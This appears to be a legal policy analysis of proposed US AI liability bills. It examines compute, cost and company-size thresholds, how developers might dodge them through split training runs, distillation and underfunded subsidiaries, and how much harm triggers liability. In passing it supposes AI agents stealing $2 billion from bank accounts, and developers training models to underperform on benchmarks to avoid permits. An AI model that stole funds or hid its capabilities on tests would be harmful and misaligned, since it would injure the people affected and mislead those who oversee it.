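| Training compute | H 5224, ARCH Act | Training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer | Stop just short of the line, or leave some computation out of the count |
| Training cost | H 5224 | Training cost more than $100 million at market prices | The developer, which makes the estimate | Estimate low |
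| Capability | ARCH Act | The model could cause a catastrophe | Everyone, once it has caused one | Hardly possible after a catastrophe |
| Compute, then benchmarks | Center for AI Policy's 2024 act | At least 10²⁴ FLOP; for the stricter tiers, dangerous or near-frontier capabilities | The developer, which runs the tests | Hold down scores on the listed tests |
| Company size | SB 53 | Revenue or spending above a set sum | The company and its auditors | Sell little, or book research as something else |
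| No threshold | H 8052 | The defendant trained or fine-tuned the system | Often public | Write instructions for a model instead of fine-tuning it |

### Proving how much compute a model used

An outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the training run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second pass 10²⁶ operations after 58 days. But AI companies rarely publish these numbers. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public compute estimate for any of that year's closed frontier models, whose developers don't release the weights.

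A victim would therefore have to sue first and then demand the training logs in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. SB 53 could help because, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when deploying it. That report would make it awkward for the developer to tell a court that its model was below the threshold. The developer could still try, because SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications, and neither the ARCH Act nor H 5224 makes clear whether to count it.

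*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists other questions a statute would have to settle, such as whether to count compute used for failed runs or for synthetic data (training material that another model produces). Suppose a statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, and 1 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If synthetic data doesn't count, the total falls to 9.5 × 10²⁵, and a person harmed by the model could not bring a claim under the statute.

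Both texts would be easier to apply if they listed what counts toward the threshold and presumed that a defendant exceeded it unless the defendant produced its logs. The Future of Life Institute's own product liability bill lets a court draw the inference least favorable to the defendant when records are missing, but the ARCH Act has no such rule.

H 5224 also applies the 10²⁶ threshold to the compute that went into the model that caused the injury, while the Future of Life Institute's Act applies it to any run the company has ever conducted or directed. A company that has exceeded the threshold once can therefore be liable under the Act for its smaller models too.

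The ARCH Act's approach is better because a small model can be highly capable. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly have missed it. Epoch AI, a research institute, later concluded that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (*AI software progress*). Developers also update their models' weights almost weekly, according to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A victim suing under H 5224 might therefore have to establish which version caused the injury before asking how much compute it used.

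Compute thresholds made more sense when developers improved models mainly by making the initial training run bigger. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, scale then roughly predicted capability, and governments could follow it by tracking chips and energy. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still defends the thresholds as a simple, imprecise way to select models for closer attention. That works in a regulatory system, where the selected models can then be evaluated. A liability statute has no such second step, so people harmed by a model that falls below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for example, lose the strict liability claim.

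### What a cost test adds

Under H 5224, the training compute must also have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The likely defendant therefore makes the estimate, and a victim who disputes it would probably have to show that it was unreasonable.

The bill's main figures match those of SB 1047, which Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) sets out. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a later amendment added the cost requirement to SB 1047 because critics feared that cheaper compute would bring ordinary models within the bill. The requirement prevents that, but it also lets powerful models fall outside the bill. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs slightly more than $100 million today. If the price of compute halves, a developer can use almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without passing the cost threshold, even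 though better training methods may have made each operation more productive by then.

The thresholds for fine-tuned models in the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 bill also leave a gap. A fine-tuned model is a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. It is a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost no more than $1 million. If a bank spends $5 million fine-tuning a covered model, the result is neither. Unless a court treated it as a copy "combined with other software", nobody, including the company that trained the original, would be strictly liable for what it did. The drafters could close the gap by defining a derivative as any fine-tuned copy that is not itself a covered model.

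### How a fixed compute line ages

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / rᵗ after t years. It will take 10²⁵ when rᵗ = 10, which happens after

t = 1 / log₁₀(r) years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
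|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 |

A company could match a 10²⁶ model of December 2026 with a tenth of the compute by early 2029 at the 3-fold rate, or by spring 2028 at the 6-fold rate. If compute prices stayed the same, a $100 million training run would then cost $10 million, which many more companies could afford. If that were a company's largest training run, the company would not be a frontier developer under the ARCH Act, regardless of how many deaths its model caused.

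Nobody knows the true rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars on the estimates he reviews run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. He attributes the uncertainty to poor data, since researchers often don't know how much compute a model used and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has the same difficulty, and its estimates of the yearly gain among models with similar compute budgets run from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

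The 3-fold rate is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83-fold, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites and then questions. It argues that much of the measured progress may come from innovations that help mainly at large scale, and that companies benefited because they kept increasing compute. If so, the threshold could become outdated more slowly than the table suggests once growth in compute slows.

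At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes several capability levels, fits a line for each through the models that reached it with the least training compute, and takes a weighted average of the slopes. At 60-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, in under seven months. Ho warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

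Even so, most of these estimates imply that a fixed compute threshold will miss dangerous models within a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and that the approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies build bigger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10²⁶ at about two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would waste scarce attention on such a long list. This is much less of a problem for a liability statute, because a developer whose model harms nobody pays no damages. The developer may still have to buy insurance, but no official has to inspect it.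 Drafters of a liability statute can therefore set a lower threshold than drafters of a licensing law.

The best argument for a high threshold is that many small developers could not pay a damages judgment, so lowering the threshold would do little for their victims unless the statute also required insurance.

### Capability and benchmark tests

The ARCH Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, which any modern chatbot can do. It must also have capabilities sufficient to cause catastrophic harm.

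The second part, the capability test, adds little to what victims must prove in a lawsuit. They can sue only after a catastrophe, and they already have to prove that the model caused it. A model that has killed 100 people was capable of killing 100 people. A developer might reply that its model was only one of several causes and could not have done so much damage alone, but that is an argument about causation. In practice, the [10²⁶] threshold in the definition of a frontier developer almost entirely determines who is covered. The Act puts that number in brackets for each legislature to fill in, and changing it would change the bill's scope more than any edit to the capability test.

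Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties. This is a serious problem for a law that applies before any harm occurs, since a company that runs no tests may avoid coverage. It matters much less for the ARCH Act, because a company that never tested its model would be just as liable after a catastrophe. The capability test might matter more if the attorney general sought an injunction before any harm had occurred, because the state would then have to prove a danger that experts may dispute.

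The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act classifies systems first by training compute and then by capability. A system is initially of low concern if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and of medium concern otherwise. Medium-concern systems need monthly tests, and a score of 80% on any of several listed benchmarks moves a system into the high-concern tier, where the developer needs permits. A system is also of high concern if it has a capability that could pose major security risks or is at or near the frontier. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the 10²⁴ threshold should have been higher.

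The second stage lets the act cover an efficient model that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss. But developers run the monthly tests themselves, and a developer that wants to avoid the permits could train its model to do worse on the listed benchmarks without making it less dangerous. The test would also stop distinguishing frontier models once ordinary models score 80%. In a lawsuit, the parties would argue about how the developer had prompted the model during the tests and which tools it had let the model use.

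### Company size

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, have gross revenues above $500 million. A victim could prove revenue from audited accounts far more easily than training compute from logs. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would fall below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an oversight bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has the same weakness, because it counts a developer as "large" only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months.

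Spending is a better measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A company might book research as product development or move it to a related firm to avoid coverage, but they expect this to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

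The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Its 2024 act used a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about $1 million if 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million. The two thresholds measure different things, but the new one plainly excludes many companies that the old one would have covered.

According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or $1 billion roughly every nine days, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $1 billion threshold would therefore not have covered it in 2023 unless its other research costs made up the difference. A fixed spending threshold will also cover more companies as the industry grows.

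The drawback of limiting strict liability to large companies is that it treats victims unequally. If a large company and a start-up release equally dangerous models and each model kills 100 people, only the large company's victims can sue without proving fault. The large company's greater ability to pay partly justifies this difference. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They were writing about regulation, though, where officials need to know in advance whom to supervise, whereas a court decides who should pay after learning who caused the harm.

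The ARCH Act is already partly an entity test, because it covers a company based on its largest training run. Adding an alternative spending test would also cover companies that spend heavily on many smaller runs. The definition could, for example, cover anyone who "conducted or directed a training run" above 10²⁶ FLOP or spent more than $1 billion on AI development in any year. A victim who could not get the training logs could then use the company's financial accounts to show that it is covered.

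### No threshold

Rhode Island's H 8052 treats anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one as a developer. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter. A victim would need to prove very little to show that a defendant is a developer, and the evidence may be on a public download page.

A business can stay outside this definition by not changing a model's weights. For example, a dental clinic that writes detailed instructions for a chatbot that answers patients' questions is not a developer. It may become one if it fine-tunes the same chatbot on 500 old letters, even if the answers are no different. The bill therefore gives the clinic a reason to prefer written instructions even where fine-tuning would make the chatbot safer.

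### Two undefined terms

H 8052 defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a "covered model or covered model derivative", but it deletes the 2025 bill's definitions of both terms. A court could read "covered model" as any AI system, which would make a clinic that fine-tunes its chatbot a developer. The missing definitions also leave H 8052's defenses in doubt.

It could instead borrow the 2025 definition, with its thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million. Then the clinic would be a developer only if its chatbot ran on a very large model. A student who trained a small model from scratch would still be a developer, because someone who trains a model counts as a developer even if it is not a covered model. But the student could not use either of the bill's defenses, which apply only to covered models and their derivatives, while a frontier company could use both. Probably nobody intended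 this result, and the drafters could avoid it by writing "artificial intelligence system" wherever the old terms remain.

The ARCH Act has a similar fault. It defines "frontier AI model" but refers several times to a "high-capability AI model", which it never defines. The numbering of the definitions jumps from (3) to (5), so a definition may have been lost during editing.

The mistake affects who pays for damage. The Act excludes from its definition of "high-capability model" any model built and used only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. The drafters presumably meant to exempt such models from liability, but the main liability clause applies to "frontier models". If a frontier developer built a model only to balance loads on a power grid, and the model caused a long regional blackout, the developer would cite the exclusion. The victims would answer that the exclusion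 concerns a different term, and that a model able to analyse demand and plan supply meets the definition of a frontier model.

The special rule for published weights also uses the undefined term. A company that had published a model's weights could argue that this rule did not apply to it, but the general rule might then apply instead, and that rule does not limit liability to foreseeable harm or to the five years after release. Writing "frontier AI model" throughout would settle both disputes.

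### The open-source objection

TechNet argues that H 8052's definition of a developer is too broad and would "significantly chill" the release of open-source models. A person who publishes a model for research could be liable after someone they have never heard of modifies and uses it.

The objection is convincing for small developers. A volunteer who gives a model away earns nothing from it, so they have little reason to accept even a small chance of financial ruin. Some would stop publishing, including some whose models would never have hurt anyone. Victims would gain little, because a volunteer's savings would rarely cover a serious injury.

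A narrower definition would meet this objection. For example:

> "Developer" means a person that trained or fine-tuned the artificial intelligence system and that, together with its affiliates, has spent more than $100 million on training such systems.

The definition would exclude students, volunteers, most start-ups and the dental clinic. It would cover a large company's small models as well as its large ones, and would not depend on a FLOP count. New York's RAISE Act is a precedent. Gluck explains that the version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such training, and exempted universities engaged in academic research. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces that text.

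Under the new, narrower definition, people hurt by a small company's AI would have to rely on negligence or product liability, and H 8052's absolute defenses would weaken those claims too. A drafter who adopted this definition should therefore also limit the defenses to the strict liability claim, as H 5224 did.

It would not fully satisfy TechNet either, because a company that had spent billions on training would still be liable for models it had published and could no longer control. But such a company can test a model before release, withhold the riskiest versions and insure against the remaining risk, so the case for exempting it is much weaker than the case for exempting a volunteer.

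## Stopping evasion through split training runs and shell companies

If liability depends on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can try to avoid it by splitting training across several runs or affiliated companies so that each stays below the threshold. If it can't, it can still place the model in a company with little money. Neither step makes the model safer, and either can leave victims with no claim or with a claim against a company that can't pay.

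### Dividing a training run

Developers routinely save a model partway through training and continue later, so a run is easy to split. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves it, and continues training a month later with another 9 × 10²⁵. The two stages use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and the finished model should be about as capable as if the company had never paused.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act covers a company that "conducted or directed a training run using aggregate computational resources exceeding" 10²⁶ FLOP. The word "aggregate" stops a company from counting each data centre separately. It doesn't clearly stop a company from pausing training and counting each half separately, because the Act adds up resources within one "training run" and never defines where a run ends. Victims would argue that a pause doesn't turn one run into two. They would probably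 win if the company had planned both halves together, but would have a harder case if it had sold the first version for six months before continuing.

A company could also train four specialist models with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and add a program that sends each question to the right one. The company would have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but in four separate runs. The combined product may well be worse than one large model, though.

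The New York State Senate's replacement text for the RAISE Act handles the paused run better because it counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. It would still not cover the four specialist models, because it counts each model's compute separately.

The $100 million spending test in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act left out training runs that a developer had split to avoid the law. The test applied to a developer's frontier models "in aggregate", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), but an ordinary model counted as a frontier model only if it had itself used more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million.

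Adding up every run a company has ever made would go too far the other way. A company with 1,000 small models of 10²³ FLOP each would reach 10²⁶ FLOP without owning anything close to the frontier. It would be better to add up everything that went into one product:

> Training compute includes all computation that the developer and its affiliates used, in one or more runs, to produce the model, any earlier version of it, and any models combined with it.

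### Fine-tuning or distilling in another company

The reference to affiliates matters because a developer can divide training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and hands it to a sister company, which continues with another 8 × 10²⁵. The ARCH Act extends its definition of a developer to companies under common control with "such a person", meaning one that already meets the definition. Neither company meets it, and the Act doesn't combine their totals, so the extension covers neither.

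The New York text and California's SB 1047 define "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". Two sister companies following one training plan would fit that description, so a court could treat them as a single developer. The ARCH Act doesn't define "person", and this definition could be added to it.

A company can also pass on a model's abilities by distillation, training a new model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. Distillation usually takes far less compute than training the stronger model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and never releases it, while a separate company distils it with 10²⁴ FLOP and sells the result. The ARCH Act's "chain of development" includes the developer of any model from which the harmful one was derived through fine-tuning or distillation, so the original developer remains liable for a model that another company made and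 sold.

The company that distilled the model is in the chain only if it is a frontier developer itself. If it has never conducted a large training run and different people manage it, victims can't sue it under the Act. A group could exploit this by putting its money in the distilling company and leaving the original developer with little.

The present tense in part of the definition of a frontier developer may let both the seller and the buyer of a model escape liability. A frontier developer must have "conducted or directed" a large run, and must also be a person that "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. Suppose the original developer sells its model and closes its laboratory. Neither company would then meet both requirements, because the seller no longer controls a model and the buyer never conducted a run. A court might avoid this result by pointing out that the chain of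 development plainly includes past training. The drafters could remove the doubt by writing "has developed, maintained or controlled".

One version of New York's RAISE bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. That minimum excludes small projects, such as an intern at a firm distilling a large public model for a few hundred dollars. But it would also miss the 10²⁴ FLOP distillation above, which would cost about $1 million if 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million.

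### The fine-tuning gap in H 5224

Rhode Island's H 5224 has no chain of development, so victims have no strict liability claim if a fine-tuned model is neither a covered model nor a derivative. In the earlier example of the bank, if the $5 million of fine-tuning used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the resulting model would fall below the covered-model thresholds for both compute and cost, and the fine-tuning cost would exceed the $1 million limit for a fine-tuned derivative.

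The size of the gap depends on the price of compute.

| Price of 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest fine-tune that is a derivative | Fine-tune needed for a new covered model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $25 million | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | More than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $10 million | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |

Any fine-tune between the two figures in a row falls into the gap. The $5 million example belongs to the middle row. At every price, the upper limit is at least ten times the lower one, so the gap shifts but doesn't close as compute gets cheaper.

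A developer could deliberately use the gap to avoid liability. If it expects to pay $50 million in damages over a model's life, it has a financial incentive to make a subsidiary spend $5 million on fine-tuning before release, even if the fine-tuning does nothing useful.

Victims would rely on the last item in the definition of a derivative, a copy of a covered model that "has been combined with other software". They have a good argument based on the wording alone. The bill refers to "a copy of a covered model that has been fine-tuned", so a fine-tuned copy is still a copy. Any model that hurts someone is running with other software, such as a chat interface or the program that lets an agent use a browser.

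If this argument is right and every model in use is "combined with other software", the $1 million limit almost never matters, and courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless. The developer would say that the item covers ordinary copies built into products and that the legislature dealt with fine-tuned copies separately. The bill also numbers this item (4), as if it were a new definition, when it should be (iv), but a judge would probably treat that as a typing error. The main dispute could go either way, so the provision doesn't reliably close the gap.

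SB 1047, from which Rhode Island took these definitions, did not originally have this problem. In April 2024 the bill, then titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), treated any copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative. The June text excluded models fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original's training compute. By July, the threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), which does not mention cost.

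The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a model fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards would not be a derivative. Rhode Island's drafters replaced "exceeds" $10 million with "does not exceed" $1 million, which covered the cheap fine-tunes but left out those costing between $1 million and $10 million.

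The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), an oversight bill from Senator Barry Finegold, copies California's wording but may have closed the gap by accident. SB 1047 included copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", while the Massachusetts bill includes those with modifications "related to fine-tuning". Under that wording, every fine-tuned copy is a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. California's April 2024 definition deliberately has the same effect and is much easier to read.

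### The parent that pays but does not manage

A developer above the threshold can still limit what it pays by keeping its model in a thinly funded subsidiary. If the subsidiary has $500 million and its model causes $10 billion in harm, the victims recover 5 cents on the dollar. Like any other judgment-proof company, the subsidiary also has less reason to prevent the harm.

Under the ARCH Act's control test, a company counts as a frontier developer if it controls one, or is under common control with one, by exercising "day-to-day managerial authority" over how AI models are built, tested or released. If a parent company's executives choose its subsidiary's training runs and approve each release, victims can collect from the parent without having to show that anyone set up the subsidiary to avoid liability.

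A parent company that provides the money but leaves the management to others probably escapes liability. Suppose it owns every share of a subsidiary, appoints the board, contributes $5 billion a year and takes the profits, while the subsidiary's own executives decide what to train and release. The parent controls the subsidiary in the ordinary sense but lacks the day-to-day managerial authority that the Act requires. The Act also excludes any "passive investor, lender, licensor, or individual member of a governing body" without such authority. Even if victims could show that a sole shareholder isn't passive, the parent would still not meet the managerial test.

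Their best argument would be that the parent "directed" the training run. That might be true of a parent that approved $2 billion for one particular model, but it probably isn't true of one that sent the same sum every January with no conditions.

The carve-out is sensible for a pension fund that owns 2% of a developer and has no say in what it trains. But the same test gives a parent company an incentive to neglect safety. A parent that sets up a safety team with a veto over releases becomes liable because it is exercising authority over "evaluation" and "release". It may avoid liability if it disbands the team and keeps funding the developer.

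American environmental law has a similar rule. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is directly liable for the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's polluted site only if the parent managed or conducted the facility's operations relating to pollution, and that ordinary supervision of the subsidiary is not enough.

The New York text defines an affiliate more broadly, as anyone who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person, directly or through intermediaries. It has no managerial requirement, so the parent in the example would clearly be an affiliate. New York uses the definition to add up a group's revenue, but the ARCH Act could use it to decide who pays. Several investors with 20% each would still not be affiliates unless they acted together, which seems right if none of them can dictate what the developer does.

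H 5224 has no control test. It defines the developer as the person that "performs the initial training", so victims who wanted to hold a parent company liable would have to rely on ordinary corporate law.

### Piercing the corporate veil

Corporate law treats a company as a separate person, and its owners normally risk only what they invested. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold an owner liable for the company's debts. The tests vary by state, but a claimant must usually show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and that treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Typical evidence includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and company money spent on private bills.

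Having too little capital in a company is often not enough by itself to make its owner personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run over by a taxi in New York alleged that the owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. A developer that places each model in its own small company would be using much the same structure.

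The best-known count of veil-piercing cases is Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), which examined about 1,600 reported decisions. Courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, but in only about 31% of tort cases. These rates probably overstate the chance of success in a typical case, because people tend to litigate the cases they have some chance of winning. Thompson also found no case of a court holding the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable.

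A frontier developer would be difficult to hold liable for its subsidiary's actions. Its lawyers would give the subsidiary its own board, accounts and contracts, and many courts apply the law of the state where the subsidiary is incorporated, a state the developer chooses.

### Telling courts to disregard the corporate structure

SB 1047 would have replaced this doctrine with a shorter test. Its final text required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies, which lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them. This applied only if the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when they developed their corporate structure, and if that structure "would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages, or injunctive relief" as a result.

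The April and June texts had a similar clause, but it mentioned only penalties and injunctive relief, so a structure that left enough money for the state's penalties but not for damages might have survived. The clause also did not specify who had to have taken the steps. The final text required the affiliates themselves to have taken them, required proof that those steps frustrated recovery, and limited the clause to "the maximum extent allowed by law".

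The Massachusetts bill copies the final test almost word for word. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes New York's law as letting regulators pierce the corporate veil for "bad-faith structuring". This probably refers to an earlier version, because the section on violations in the State Senate's replacement text contains no such clause. The ARCH Act and H 5224, the two drafts here that would impose strict liability, also lack one.

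The California test is easier to meet than the common law one, because a claimant need not show mixed accounts or total domination. It would reach the parent that pays but does not manage, if the claimant could prove its purpose. That may be hard, because attorney-client privilege may cover the advice that led to the structure, and the developer can usually offer another reason for it, such as tax or an outside investor's wishes. The word "unreasonably" adds to the difficulty, because people form limited companies partly to limit liability, and the law generally accepts this.

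A drafter could avoid the inquiry into motive by making the parent a guarantor:

> If a frontier developer cannot pay a judgment under this Act, any person that held a majority of its voting power when it trained or released the model shall pay the remainder.

The clause need not mention sister companies, because a parent's assets include its shares in them. It also applies to a parent that had honest reasons for a separate subsidiary, so some large companies might prefer to hold 49% of an AI developer or stay out of the industry. That seems an acceptable drawback in a statute limited to catastrophes, since a parent that takes most of the profits is a better candidate to bear the loss than the victims.

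### Moving assets out before a judgment

A subsidiary that is well funded when it releases a model may have no assets left by the time victims win in court. In most states, a creditor can ask a court to undo a transfer made with intent to hinder creditors. The creditor can also challenge a transfer for which the debtor received too little, if the debtor was left with unreasonably small assets for its business. A subsidiary that paid its parent a $3 billion dividend the week after a disaster would probably have to recover the money.

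Earlier transfers are safer for the developer because the right to challenge one usually expires after about four years. A dividend paid in 2027 could not be recovered after a disaster in 2032. Payments at market price are safer still. If a subsidiary earns $2 billion a year and pays affiliates a fair $1.95 billion for chips, data centres and patents, it never builds up assets, even though no transfer is improper.

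SB 1047's clause might not stop a developer from paying out its assets as dividends, because it covers steps in developing the "corporate structure", and a dividend doesn't change that structure. The ARCH Act has no clause on asset transfers. The attorney general could ask for an injunction against a transfer, but the Act gives victims no special right to have assets frozen before judgment.

Wage law offers a possible model. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2023), a bill on unpaid wages, would change the grounds for attachment, a court order that secures a defendant's property while a case is pending. It would also let victims of wage theft pursue the ten members with the largest stakes in a limited liability company. An attachment clause in an AI statute would have to leave the developer enough money to keep its models secure, because a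 developer that can't pay its security staff may cause a second disaster.

The replacement RAISE text would make ownership transfers harder to hide. A large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, and a privately held one must list everyone who holds, or held in the previous five years, a stake of 5% or more. The disclosures go to a state office, so victims would still need a way to obtain them. Requiring developers to prove they have funds before release would spare victims much of the work of pursuing owners.

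### Do companies reorganise to escape liability?

The classic study is *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins. They examined whether, as the threat of liability grew, small firms multiplied more in American industries with serious long-term hazards, such as exposure to carcinogens, than in others. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

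The effect is large, but the study inferred the motive from the pattern. It didn't track individual companies moving dangerous work into new ones, and small firms may have spread in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as lighter enforcement of safety rules. The hazards were also diseases that appear decades after exposure, when a small firm may have closed, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen within weeks of a release.

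Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) has a stronger design because it uses the *Bestfoods* decision, which increased parent companies' protection from liability more in some parts of the country than in others because lower courts had applied different rules. Where protection grew, subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% compared with those of other plants. This appeared to result from lower spending on pollution control, not higher production. The finding is evidence against the ARCH Act's managerial test, since the parents in the study didn't have to create a new company to benefit from a narrow definition of control.

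Large companies also reorganise to limit their liability. In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy within days. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. It could draw on a funding agreement backed by its parent, worth about $61.5 billion. A developer trying to avoid the same result would promise its subsidiary much less.

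Training a frontier model takes far more money than the small firms in the 1990 study had, but the company that owns the model does not have to own the chips, buildings or cash. Its main asset could be the model itself, which might be worth very little if it caused 100 deaths.

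## How severe the harm must be

Rhode Island's H 5224 would make a developer strictly liable for a single broken arm. Under the ARCH Act, as its drafters describe it, if a developer's models caused 99 deaths in a year, the families could recover damages only by proving negligence, a defect or some other existing claim.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 bill covers "all injuries to a non-user" that would count as actual harm in an ordinary negligence case, except defamation. According to What's Up Newp (2025), the sponsors wanted victims of accidental harm to have legal recourse. Senator Victoria Gu also argued that liability would encourage developers to take appropriate precautions, and both aims apply regardless of how many people an accident hurts.

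Under section 3(2) of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, harm is catastrophic if an AI model causes any of the following:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months, across all of one developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold or time period.

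A victim can't combine different kinds of harm to meet a threshold. An accident that caused 90 deaths, 400 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage would fall short of every threshold, even if a court counted the dead among the injured.

The property test also has a gap for theft. If AI agents stole $2 billion from bank accounts, the developer could argue that the agents had taken property without damaging it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), avoids this by counting "damage to, or loss of, property" and including intangible property. The New York State Senate's text for the RAISE Act adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. The ARCH Act could borrow both clauses.

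### How other laws use similar figures

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that an amendment replaced this with California's figure of more than 50. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

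| Text | People | Money | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Defines the harms that developers must guard against, and bars release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks that safety plans and reports must cover |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53; victims get no right to sue |
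| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Shields some developers from liability |
| ARCH Act | 100 dead or 500 injured, in one event or over twelve months | More than $1 billion over twelve months | Decides whether victims can claim without proving fault |

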